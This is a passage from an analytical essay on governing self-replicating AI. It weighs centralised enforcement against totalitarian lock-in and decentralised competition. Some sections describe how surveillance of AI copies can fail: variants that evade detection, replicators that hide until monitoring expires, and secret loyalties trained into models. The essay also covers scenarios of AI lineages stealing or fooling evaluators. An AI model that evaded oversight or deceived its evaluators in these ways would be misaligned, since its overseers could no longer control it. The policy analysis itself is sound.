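The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this reasoning could lead people into the greater danger. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he examines governments, such as Stalin's and Mao's, that tried to make ordinary people willing servants of their rulers. These governments killed over 100 million civilians, although they needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power.

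These regimes did not last, and Caplan thinks the reason was succession. When a ruler dies, the regime survives only if the successors still believe in it. In extracts on the economics site Econlib (2005), he argues that rival states make that belief hard to maintain. A totalitarian state will fall dangerously behind more successful countries unless its future leaders learn from them, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system.

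Technology could remove this weakness by solving the succession problem. If leaders lived much longer, they would need replacing less often. Caplan also suggests, in a passage that Econlib reprints, that a regime could use genetic tests to detect likely sceptics, since political orientation is partly heritable. AI could solve the problem more directly, because an AI official with locked goals, or a copy of one loyal official restarted every week, would never age or stop supporting the regime.

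The other development is world government. Such a regime would have no foreign countries to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative with little harm to itself.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next 1,000 years, and last for at least another 1,000, at 5%. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. He calls the 5% a guess, and nobody could test such figures, but they help show how much a single world enforcer would have to achieve. On his numbers, uniting the world adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny compared with keeping the current number of countries, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of some equally bad disaster by more than that. Someone who thinks harmful selection among AI systems has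 a 40% chance of ruining the future, and that a world government would cut this to 5%, should therefore favour one, while someone who puts the original risk at 10% should not.

A body that only enforced limits on AI would be less dangerous than a full world government. But Caplan, quoted in Econlib (2008), warns that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could prepare the way for totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that somebody could take control of a worldwide monitoring system. It argues that lasting tyranny isn't particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and other countries. A single enforcer with reliable AI police would weaken both kinds of resistance.

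Bostrom warns of a related danger in a note. AI police and robot workers could remove two reasons rulers now have not to kill much of their own population, which are that it would cause revolts and wreck the economy. He adds that such rulers would also have less reason to kill, since they could stay in power and grow rich without doing so.

Tyranny would also make the enforcer worse at its job. Caplan explains that people in a totalitarian state are afraid to pass on bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A local official who expected to be punished for letting a replicator escape might not report the escape while the replicator was still small enough to stop.

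### Whether control has to be complete

Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, asks for "strict and complete" control and doesn't mention centralisation. It doesn't object to evolving AI systems inside a well-defined sandbox, which it calls an interesting way to find solutions people would miss.

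Control could be complete without being centralised if every country enforced the same rules on its own territory. Centralisation is simpler when copying requires special equipment. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on robots that reproduce, proposed restricting reproduction to one or a few centres, which could limit the number built each day, test new robots before release and shut down the whole process. Copying AI software takes only a computer, rather than the 3D printers and assembly machines that robots need, so restricting it to a centre would require preventing every other computer from doing it.

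Imperfect control selects for replicators that evade it only if some variants are better at evading it than others, so the argument for complete control depends on why control is imperfect. Suppose each copy of a replicator would leave five more if nobody interfered, and compare two ways of removing 90% of the new copies. In the first, inspectors wipe nine machines in ten, chosen at random. The surviving copies were lucky, and their descendants are no better at surviving. The reproduction number R is 0.5 for every variant, so the replicator dies out. In the second, software scans every machine but can't recognise one variant in ten. R again starts at 0.5 on average, but it is zero for the variants the software recognises and five for the one it doesn't, which soon takes over.

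Incomplete control can therefore work if its mistakes are random, but wiping nine machines in ten is hardly less intrusive than complete control. Inspectors could do far less if replicators spread more slowly. If better passwords and updates reduced the number of further copies each copy makes from five to 1.2, removing just over a sixth of copies at random would be enough, compared with more than four-fifths before. Securing devices reduces the need for surveillance, though a variant that got past the new security would restore it.

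In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues themselves use an example that supports partial control. They argue that people knew before Covid how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained every route. No health authority has absolute control over contact between people and animals, but reducing risky contact would still have made a pandemic less likely. Rana and Singh likewise aim their rules at developers of high-impact agents, so an auditor can check lineage records and revoke signatures without watching the public.

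Such measures are worth having against AI systems that escape from large developers and against those that replicate slowly. They wouldn't be enough if a small model could spread quickly across ordinary devices while hiding. In that case, Müller and colleagues would be right about how much control prevention requires, but that wouldn't show that any institution could safely hold that much control.

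### Safeguards on the enforcer

Bostrom suggests reducing the danger with "structured transparency", in which the surveillance system works only if several independent parties consent, and each official sees only what a particular decision requires. Suppose five bodies hold the keys to the system's records and act independently. Each has a 10% chance of trying to abuse the records and a 10% chance of blocking a legitimate request.

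| Who must agree to open the records | Chance of abuse | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five bodies to agree reduces both risks, but only if the bodies are independent. If one government appoints three of them, it can open the records by itself. Divided authority also slows decisions, and a replicator that doubled every three days would multiply about 25-fold during a two-week dispute.

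Another safeguard is monitoring that reveals only breaches. A cloud provider could publish an encrypted record of how many agents each customer runs, with a mathematical proof that no customer exceeds its limit. Anyone could check the proof without learning who the customers were or what they were doing. But the proof covers only what the provider put in the record, so somebody still has to check that the record is complete. Investigators would also lose the chance to notice suspicious behaviour that no rule describes, and a harmful variant would pass the check if the customer running it stayed within the limit. Whoever defines a breach also has great power. A government could change the definition from unauthorised copying to forbidden opinions and use the same monitoring system to enforce it.

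Independent inspectors could check the record and the enforcer. But companies and states would have to show outsiders their most valuable secrets, and a model with 27 billion parameters is small enough to carry out on a memory stick. States have reason to be suspicious of inspections, because American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq for its own spying in the 1990s. When this became public, it helped Iraq justify keeping inspectors out.

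Bostrom acknowledges that even a well-designed system may fail in ways that appear only after years of normal use. Others may also copy it without its safeguards. These risks are a reason to give the enforcer's powers an expiry date, though experience with such dates is discouraging. When the US Congress widened the government's power to demand business records after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it set the new power to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept extending it, and it didn't lapse until 2020. For several of those years the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which the public learned only from a leak in 2013. Legislators can't judge whether to renew a power if they don't know how the government uses it.

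Engineers could make an expiry date harder to ignore by building it into the hardware. The reporting function in monitored chips would stop working on a fixed date unless several legislatures each signed a renewal. A government that wanted to keep watching would need the other legislatures' consent or new chips. But any one legislature could end the reporting by refusing to sign, and a replicator that stayed hidden until the date passed could then spread without being reported.

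## Value drift or premature lock-in

A government that keeps its power to inspect AI systems after an emergency ends can stop replicators, but it can also decide which values those systems serve for as long as nobody can remove it. If no government has this power, competition determines those values instead. Three premises make this a dilemma.

1. If nobody restrains competition, the values that spread among AI systems, companies and states are those that help their holders grow, whether or not people would choose them.
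2. A power strong enough to restrain competition everywhere and indefinitely is also strong enough to make its own values permanent.
3. Present values contain serious mistakes, which permanence would preserve.

The first premise gives people a reason to build such a power, and the other two give them a reason to fear it.

Assadi defends a cautious form of the first premise. Competition has produced many good things, but success in competition is not the same as moral worth, and it would be strange if the two always went together. He uses Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for competition that permanently leaves the future far worse than it could have been. Competition may also change what people and AI systems want before anyone stops it. A power that then took control would choose the future using values that competition had already shaped.

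The third premise rests mostly on history. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill says that Aristotle was brilliant and took morality seriously, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could have good things only if others were slaves. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold beliefs that later generations will find just as appalling.

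### Telling drift from progress

Ancestors' disgust and descendants' approval don't show whether a change in values is progress. An eighteenth-century sugar planter who could see the future might detest both a world where slavery is illegal everywhere and one where most workers are copied minds that cheerfully let their employers delete them every evening. The inhabitants of each world would say that morality had advanced.

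One could judge a change in values by its cause. In a passage quoted in Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion. He doesn't think a society is morally better because it has more children or a faster-growing economy. But few large changes come about only through reason and persuasion. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith describes Hanson's view that human values have changed mainly through competition, chance, and economic and technological change. American slavery ended after a civil war, which the side with more people and factories won. A test that accepted only changes made by persuasion would reject the end of slavery.

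A more useful question is whether people would have approved of the change even if it were bad. Employers who delete their digital workers every evening will copy the workers who don't mind, so the copies would approve of the practice whether it was harmless or terrible. Very few freed slaves wanted to go back, and their judgment is much better evidence because they had lived under both arrangements and nobody had selected them for liking freedom.

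Suppose an observer thinks a change is equally likely to be good or bad. If the people affected would approve of 99% of both good and bad changes, the observer learns nothing from their approval. If they would approve of 80% of good changes but only 20% of bad ones, their approval should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the change is good from 50% to 80%.

Another test is whether a basic value has changed or only its application. *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a debate in which Hanson's opponent says she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but would mind losing the wish to eat food she enjoys. By this test, abolition could be progress because it applied an old belief, that nobody may treat a person as property, to people the law had excluded. The test is hard to use, though. When Hanson asks for a worrying example, his opponent suggests AI systems that just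 want to make a profit, and he replies that people already want that.

Neither test works on beings designed to approve of the change. To recognise drift later, people would need witnesses whom the change hasn't shaped, such as communities that keep the old way of life or saved copies of earlier AI systems. They could report what had been lost, but they shouldn't have a veto, because the planter would have used one to block abolition.

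### Hanson on descendants' values

Hanson accepts that competition will change values but regards this as normal. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he makes three assumptions that don't involve AI:

- Human culture is very flexible.
- Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy.
- Technology and the economy will change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

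If Hanson is right about the new pace of change, a person would see as much change in 80 years as 4,000 years would bring at today's pace. Descendants would then have very different values even if they were all human. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson had already concluded that older people would increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike.

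He extends the argument to AI in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He defines "genes" as whatever parts of people code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says most of these have been in culture rather than DNA for at least 10,000 years. People are now giving AI systems tendencies towards friendship, art, law and liberty, and he expects AI systems to pass these on to the systems they build. He therefore considers AI systems people's literal descendants, and says natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, however strange those descendants are. He compares restricting AI systems to forbidding people to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

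This is a good reply to anyone who objects to AI systems only because they would be different. But natural selection also favours parasites, so what it favours doesn't settle what people should want. AI systems may also lose what they inherit. If caring about friendship slows copying, selection can remove it over later generations, as it removes the office assistant's safety check.

Hanson also hopes that older minds might retire and live off their investments, but admits this is far from assured if culture changes very fast. Carlsmith objects that by then AI systems might hold most of the hard power and no longer be bound by the rules that protect people from violence.

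Hanson doesn't welcome all drift. In a later interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argues that people have broken cultural evolution and that the resulting drift threatens civilisation. He fears that selection is failing, which is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks's worry that it will succeed.

### How AI could make lock-in last

Rulers have often tried and failed to make their values permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual causes of failure. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say a feature of the world locks in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. They claim that lock-in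 would be feasible, not that it is likely.

The founders of a permanent order would first have to preserve their values exactly. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about problems they never imagined. A stored AI mind, or a copy of a human one, could judge new cases as they arose. Error correction would protect the stored mind from corruption. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. Regular comparison and repair would keep errors from building up, and storing copies in many places would let some survive any local disaster.

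The institution would also have to keep acting on those values. An AI that runs a country must learn about the world, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting the original mind for important decisions, as Shulman's earlier scheme does with its officials, and briefing several fresh copies in different ways. If the copies' verdict depends on the order in which they heard the arguments, the institution has reason to suspect drift. It could also have fresh copies supervise experienced ones.

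Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards against value drift can also block moral learning. For example, a mind saved in 1750 and later told about the abolition of slavery might report that its successors had gone astray. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid philosophical research, or halt all technological and social change.

Lastly, nobody could be strong enough to overthrow it. Like the world government that Caplan fears, the order would have no foreign rivals, and if its soldiers, workers and officials were all loyal AI systems, it wouldn't need the population's cooperation. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for one observer working around the clock. If prices fell sixfold each decade, the yearly cost would be below $2,500 after 20 years.

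Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a society could store information and defeat rivals, but less confident that it could keep its AI systems loyal. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside alien civilisations.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that lasting effects don't require a world dictator. Two rival states could have AGI enforce a treaty between them indefinitely. Individuals could rewrite their own minds, for example to make their religious faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might make others do the same. If star systems were easy to defend, their first owners could keep them forever. A strong defensive advantage would therefore protect people from harmful competition but also preserve whatever distribution of power existed when it began.

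MacAskill also worries about parents and developers choosing the values of the next generation. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing every new mind to share its makers' morals could end it. A dictator also wouldn't need to watch citizens who were designed to love their government, because they would never rebel.

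A permanent order could also start with a temporary one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity": a government secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, it has an 81% chance of ruling indefinitely. If the chance stayed at 10% per period, the government would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually fall.

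### Doubts about permanence

Hanson replies in his review of MacAskill's book that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive people, yet their values change. Software doesn't age as people do, but it too changes and "rots". He doubts that one AI system could suddenly take over the world, and he expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. Assadi notes Hanson's related argument that a world government without competitors might govern worse and worse.

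Error correction and restarts solve part of this problem by preventing a mind from changing. But a mind that stays the same can still fail when the world changes, as old software can fail on new machines. The institution would have to either keep adapting, which risks drift, or stop the world around it from changing.

Other writers doubt the idea of lock-in more generally. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique on the blog Crooked Timber, calls it contentious to claim that society is easy to shape now and will later become rigid.

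Developers also can't yet verify an AI system's goals, so a government that used AI to lock in its constitution might lock in something nobody wanted. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would have no rivals to hurry it, so it could use slow and expensive checks. These doubts count more against stability lasting a trillion years than a thousand, but a thousand years under bad values would also be a disaster.

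### How long it pays to wait

If people expect their values to improve, they have a reason to postpone any lock-in, but waiting is also dangerous. Suppose that locking in values now would secure 0.6 of the best possible future, and that locking them in later would secure 0.9. Each century of waiting carries a 5% chance of losing everything. The expected value of waiting *n* centuries is

0.9 × 0.95ⁿ.

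After seven centuries this is 0.63, still better than 0.6. After eight it is 0.597, so waiting is the better choice for up to seven centuries. That limit depends heavily on the rate of loss.

| Chance of losing everything, per century | Longest wait that pays, in whole centuries |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 405 |
| 1% | 40 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 35% | 0 |

Lowering the loss rate extends the longest worthwhile wait more than raising the later value does. Cutting the loss rate from 5% to 1% extends that wait from seven to 40 centuries, while raising the later value from 0.9 to a perfect 1 extends it only to nine centuries.

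Seven centuries is the longest wait that beats locking in now, but a shorter wait would be better. If people could secure 0.9 after one century, they should stop waiting then. If each century instead closes half of the remaining gap between 0.6 and 0.9, then at a 5% loss rate the best time to stop is after two centuries, when the expected value is about 0.745.

Waiting could also make values worse. If there is a 20% chance that competition corrupts them, so that a later lock-in secures only 0.3, the expected value of the later lock-in falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and waiting is worthwhile for at most five centuries. On the other hand, locking in now may be worth less than 0.6 if nobody can check that the AI systems enforcing the lock have the right goals. If it is worth only 0.3, waiting would be worthwhile for up to 21 centuries. Nobody knows any of these numbers, so the calculation can't set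 a date, but it shows which beliefs would justify locking in early.

### Middle courses

Several proposals are meant to stop harmful competition without permanently locking in values. Each has to specify who holds power in the meantime and what prevents competition from resuming.

| Proposal | Who holds power meanwhile | What stops competition |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Undecided | Worldwide restraint, including a delay in settling space |
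| Fixed procedures, open values | Voters, and whoever interprets the procedures | AI systems or officials that enforce the procedures |
| Amendable constitution | Anyone able to pass or block an amendment | The constitution's enforcers |
| Temporary limits | Whoever enforces the limits | The enforcers, until the limits expire |

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the stars. MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to just tell AI to find out what is right and do it.

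Hanson (2021) rejects the plan in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. Ordinary choices often add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, so preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented catastrophes. People would also get used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might go on forever, which would itself be a lock-in.

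The proposed lengths, from centuries to a million years, make this worse. With the values in the waiting sum, waiting 10,000 years is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything is below about 0.4% per century, and waiting a million years only if it is below about one in 25,000 per century. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters alone pose a risk of about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a million-year wait would reduce the expected value to 0.33. The longest versions therefore require MacAskill's first stage, which brings the risk almost to zero.

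Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, points out that if careful, altruistic people are in charge, most of the bad futures have already been avoided. The danger lies mainly in futures where such people never get control. A long reflection is therefore a plan for what to do once people are safe, and does little to help them reach safety.

A less ambitious proposal would lock in procedures, such as elections and free debate, but leave values open to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill accepts a "lock-in paradox", in which people must fix some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

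But procedures contain values too. Suppose AI systems can vote, and there are eight million of them and eight billion people. If their number doubles every year and the human population stays the same, the AI systems will have a majority after ten years. Excluding them would lock in a judgement that their interests don't deserve a vote. Giving each lineage one vote would reward lineages that split. The procedure therefore needs a permanent rule about copying, which somebody has to choose before the reflection begins.

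An amendable constitution would let people correct such rules, though the threshold for amendment matters. The US Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment against importing slaves until 1808. After that, an amendment abolishing slavery needed the consent of three-quarters of the states. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states were slave states, so if they had all refused, abolition would have required 45 free states. The amendment was ratified in 1865, only after the Civil War. AI enforcers that perfectly upheld the constitution would have prevented the war and left slavery in place. A low threshold would make correction easier, but would also let a temporary majority remove the limits on competition. No threshold helps if governments can design future voters to like the existing constitution.

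Temporary limits avoid deciding anything permanently, but if nothing else has changed when they expire, competition resumes. A 30-year limit would be worthwhile if researchers used the time to learn how to verify AI goals. Otherwise it mostly postpones the problem, and gives the enforcer 30 years to gain enough power to keep extending its control indefinitely.

A society that never locks anything in isn't stable either. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 63% over 1,000 years. People who want to keep the future open would have to actively prevent lock-in. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill says that removing the risk altogether would be even better than locking in open-minded values.

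In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses and said that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence would be safer than any single actor. Power would rest with several governments that voters can remove. But the coalition could hold back competition only while it stayed well ahead of everyone outside it, and that lead would also let it make its own values permanent.

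## Objections from defenders of decentralisation

A coalition strong enough to hold back competition among AI systems would also end any benefits of that competition, which defenders of decentralisation think are large. They argue that competition uses knowledge no authority has, that many independent systems do not all fail together, that an authority without rivals gets worse over time, and that suppressing new kinds of mind may be wrong in itself.

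An argument for decentralisation may defend competition under rules or unlimited competition. Under rules, AI firms compete for customers, but nobody may steal and everyone observes the same limits. In unlimited competition, only rivals restrain a lineage of AI systems. A cap on replication conflicts with unlimited competition but not with competition under rules, just as fishing boats with quotas can still compete on price.

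### What a central authority can't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against colleagues who thought a planning board could run an economy.

1. Good decisions depend on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty.
2. This knowledge is scattered among many people, and most of it disappears when somebody turns it into statistics for a central office.
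3. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why.
4. Decisions should therefore rest with the people on the spot.

Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, applies this to AI agents. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. If a family's child has asthma, their agent could charge diesel lorries more to enter the street. Each lorry's agent would then decide whether to pay or take another route, and no official would need to know about the asthma.

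In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen also argues against Hendrycks that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, and can write contracts that reward good work. He asks for a formal model that includes these choices. Lo and Zhao's models now partly provide this, but they only partly support Cowen, because in them evaluators who are easy to fool spread systems that merely look helpful.

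The best reply to Hayek is that AI may change his premises. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn local know-how into data that a head office can store and copy, and can process far more of it than a human planner could. In their model, a head office oversees *N* local managers but can process information about only *K* of them. Coordination by the head office multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. Without the head office, a manager could realise a fraction α of that effort's uncoordinated value. If the head office can obtain the managers' knowledge at all, central ownership is sure to produce more when

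λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

Suppose 100 managers could each realise half the value alone. If the head office can process ten of them, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to do better. If it can process all 100, 1.5 times is enough.

Experiments with AI systems don't yet settle whether central coordination or decentralisation works better. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes a test in which having a leading model manage other models cost four times as much as letting them compete for the work, and produced worse results. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which a single strong agent beat groups of agents. They also accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, though they expect that advantage to shrink.

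Hayek's argument is compatible with a cap on replication. He conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, and how fast a replicator spreads is a scientific question. A regulator could decide how many copies are safe and auction permits for them without knowing which uses are most valuable. It would still need a separate rule against dangerous variants, because a hasty AI assistant that earns more could outbid a careful one.

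Hayek defended competition governed by rules. In a passage from *The Road to Serfdom* that PBS reprints, he wrote that beneficial competition requires "a carefully thought-out legal framework". Krier likewise wants the state to enforce contracts and ban acts that could cause a catastrophe, since nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen.

### One project or several

Governments could merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project or leave several companies competing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two.

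| | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | It has no Western rival to hurry it | Rivals scrutinise each other's safety, and a merger might prompt China to speed up |
| Power | Designers could build in checks, and let many firms sell its services | Independent experts can expose malpractice, and more people get access to advanced AI |
| Security | Fewer systems to defend, and more money to defend them | A single project attracts earlier and more serious attacks |

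Forethought's strongest conclusion is that nobody should feel confident about merging the projects, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good by concentrating power. A single project could promise to respect checks and balances, but little would stop it from breaking that promise once it was powerful enough. Competing projects sell their best systems to avoid losing customers, and a single project would have less reason to do so. It could also more easily train secret loyalties into its models, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them.

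Competition may also reward safety. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong reason to build better alignment tools.

The strongest objection to decentralisation is that each additional project is another chance to release something nobody can stop. If each project has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of disaster is 5% with one project and 23% with five, unless the other four can contain the failure. They would have to contain about 80% of failures to bring the risk back to 5%, and about 90% if racing doubled each project's chance of failing. Having several projects therefore protects better against a failure that harms only one firm's customers, or against a would-be dictator, than against an AI that replicates quickly.

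Separate companies may not fail independently, either. Krier expects many specialised agents to descend from a few common models, so a flaw in one of those models could turn up in thousands of products. Different companies' agents might also combine into something no company built. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), argue that general intelligence may first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills. They want safeguards for the groups as well as for each agent.

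Defenders of open models extend the argument for decentralisation from a few companies to everybody. If anyone can download a model, no company or government can withhold it, and outsiders can look for flaws its developer missed. ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026) agrees with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that seeking safety through extreme concentration of power is a mistake, but objects that spreading a technology widely doesn't deal with the harm it causes. It calls for clearly defined rights so that victims can bargain or sue. Suing does little good if the harm comes from a model that has copied itself across thousands of anonymous machines.

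The case for having several AI projects doesn't depend on unlimited copying, since five companies can check one another while all observing the same cap on copies. Open models are harder to reconcile with a cap because users can remove any limits the developer built in. A government would keep most of the benefit of open release if it allowed release only after a model had been tested for self-replication, but this would give the testers some control over who may publish.

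### Whether a world government would rot

In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson sorts systems into those that renew themselves and those that decay.

| Tends to renew itself | Tends to decay |
|---|---|
| The biosphere as a whole | Individual organisms, and most species |
| Industries with many different firms | Individual firms, which grow more slowly as they age |
| | Large software systems and legal codes |
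| | Empires |

In systems with many competing parts, new parts can replace those that fail. In a program or legal code, however, each change tends to make the parts depend more on each other, which makes the next change harder. An overhaul can help for a while, as when the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law. Industries can come to resemble programs and legal codes in this way if a few firms dominate them or if regulators everywhere impose the same intrusive rules. Hanson gives nuclear power as an example.

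He fears that global governance belongs on the right but leaves the question open. He also has the opposite worry. The Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt* calls a competent world government with bad values the most worrying case.

Decay would be especially serious for an authority that has to stop replicators. Suppose each copy would leave five others if nobody interfered, and the authority removes 90% of them. The reproduction number R is then 0.5. If the share the authority misses grows by 3% a year, R passes 1 in the 24th year. Until then every outbreak would die out, and the authority would have no obvious reason to think its enforcement was getting worse.

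*A Brief Chat on World Government* describes how a world government could collapse. Without rivals, an organisation declines until it is barely competent enough to survive, and then two simultaneous crises destroy it. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that a world state would also deprive people of the chance to leave a badly run country for a better one.

One reply is to make the central authority small. Hanson himself asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough, and *A Brief Chat on World Government* suggests a coordinating body above smaller units. A body that only registered AI copies would leave countries free to compete over taxes, schools and most laws. Decentralisation can also go too far. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* favours spreading power widely but warns against highly fragmented governance,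 because people then can't coordinate to pay for goods they all value.

Hanson's argument conflicts with a cap more than Hayek's does. He values competition among rule-makers as well as among those who follow the rules, and a cap works badly if some countries can opt out. But countries could try different ways of enforcing the same cap and copy whichever worked best, which would keep some of the renewal he wants.

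### Whether suppressing new minds is wrong

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should eventually give way to artificial beings so that they can use the planet's resources. His premises are that people have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if they can do so while sacrificing comparatively little, and that artificial beings might have far better lives than people do.

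Effective accelerationists (e/acc), an online movement, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Many regard the growth of intelligence as good in itself, see no reason why it should stay in human bodies, and oppose government attempts to slow AI down.

Stopping an existing AI system from copying itself may wrong that system if it has interests and wants to copy itself. This complaint is easy to confuse with one about the copies that would have been made. Preventing those copies may forgo something valuable, but many philosophers deny that it wrongs the copies, because they don't exist yet.

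When people use Shiller's argument against population caps, the strongest reply is Bostrom's point that selection favours fast growth, not good lives. Suppose a cap keeps a population at 1,000 minds, each with a well-being of 10, where zero is a life neither good nor bad. Without the cap, the population grows to a million, and competition for hardware lowers each mind's well-being.

| | Average well-being | Total well-being |
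|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minds under a cap | 10 | 10,000 |
| A million minds whose lives are just worth living | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| A million minds whose lives are slightly bad | −0.1 | −100,000 |

Someone who wants the greatest total would prefer the uncapped population in the middle row, while someone who cares about the average would prefer the cap. Nearly everyone would prefer the cap to the uncapped population in the last row, but nobody knows how to tell from the outside which uncapped population they are looking at.

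Shiller's argument is a poor defence of unlimited competition, because filling the world with beings who live well requires somebody to choose which beings to create, as a breeder does. The views of accelerationists who oppose all such control do conflict directly with caps on replication. Krier distrusts central planning but also rejects a free-for-all.

### A thief among traders

All four arguments can be tested against a case in which many AI firms operate under a common property law and one lineage discovers that theft is more profitable than trade. Suppose an agent can make $100 a month by trading or $150 by stealing, and a thief that is caught has to return the money and pay a fine. If the authorities catch one theft in ten, the fine has to be above $350 to make stealing less profitable than trading. But if the thief has only $200 to pay a fine with, the authorities have to catch more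 than one theft in seven.

Local knowledge helps at first, since victims notice missing money before anyone else and can refuse to deal with the lineage that took it. But prices give a thief no reason to stop unless someone penalises the theft. Krier leaves penalties to the state. A reader commenting on his Cosmos Institute essay objects that the owner of a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system or bribe the enforcer.

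Diversity limits the damage, because firms with different defences won't all fall for the same trick. However, the first firm to work out the trick might prefer to let its competitors fall for it too, so the law would have to require that firm to warn them.

Someone who follows Hanson might want several courts to compete. Good courts would attract honest firms, but a bad one could shelter thieves in return for a share of the proceeds. Some libertarians would do without a state. Cato Unbound acknowledges that economists doubt whether anarchy can cope with cheating and violence, but answers that most of the world has lacked effective government for most of history. That history may be a poor guide to AI systems, because the people in those societies often had to go on living beside their neighbours and could not rapidly copy themselves.

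Under the moral argument, the thieves deserve some protection but have no right to steal, because their victims may also be minds with interests. If there is any doubt, the authorities could suspend the copies instead of deleting them.

Hayek, Krier and most defenders of several projects would all want somebody to stop this lineage of thieving agents. Property law may be too slow to do it alone. If a court takes a month to decide a case, a lineage that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in that time. If each agent could start only one copy a month, the lineage would only double. A cap on copying would therefore give courts time to enforce the property law that competition depends on.

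### How competition can end in concentration

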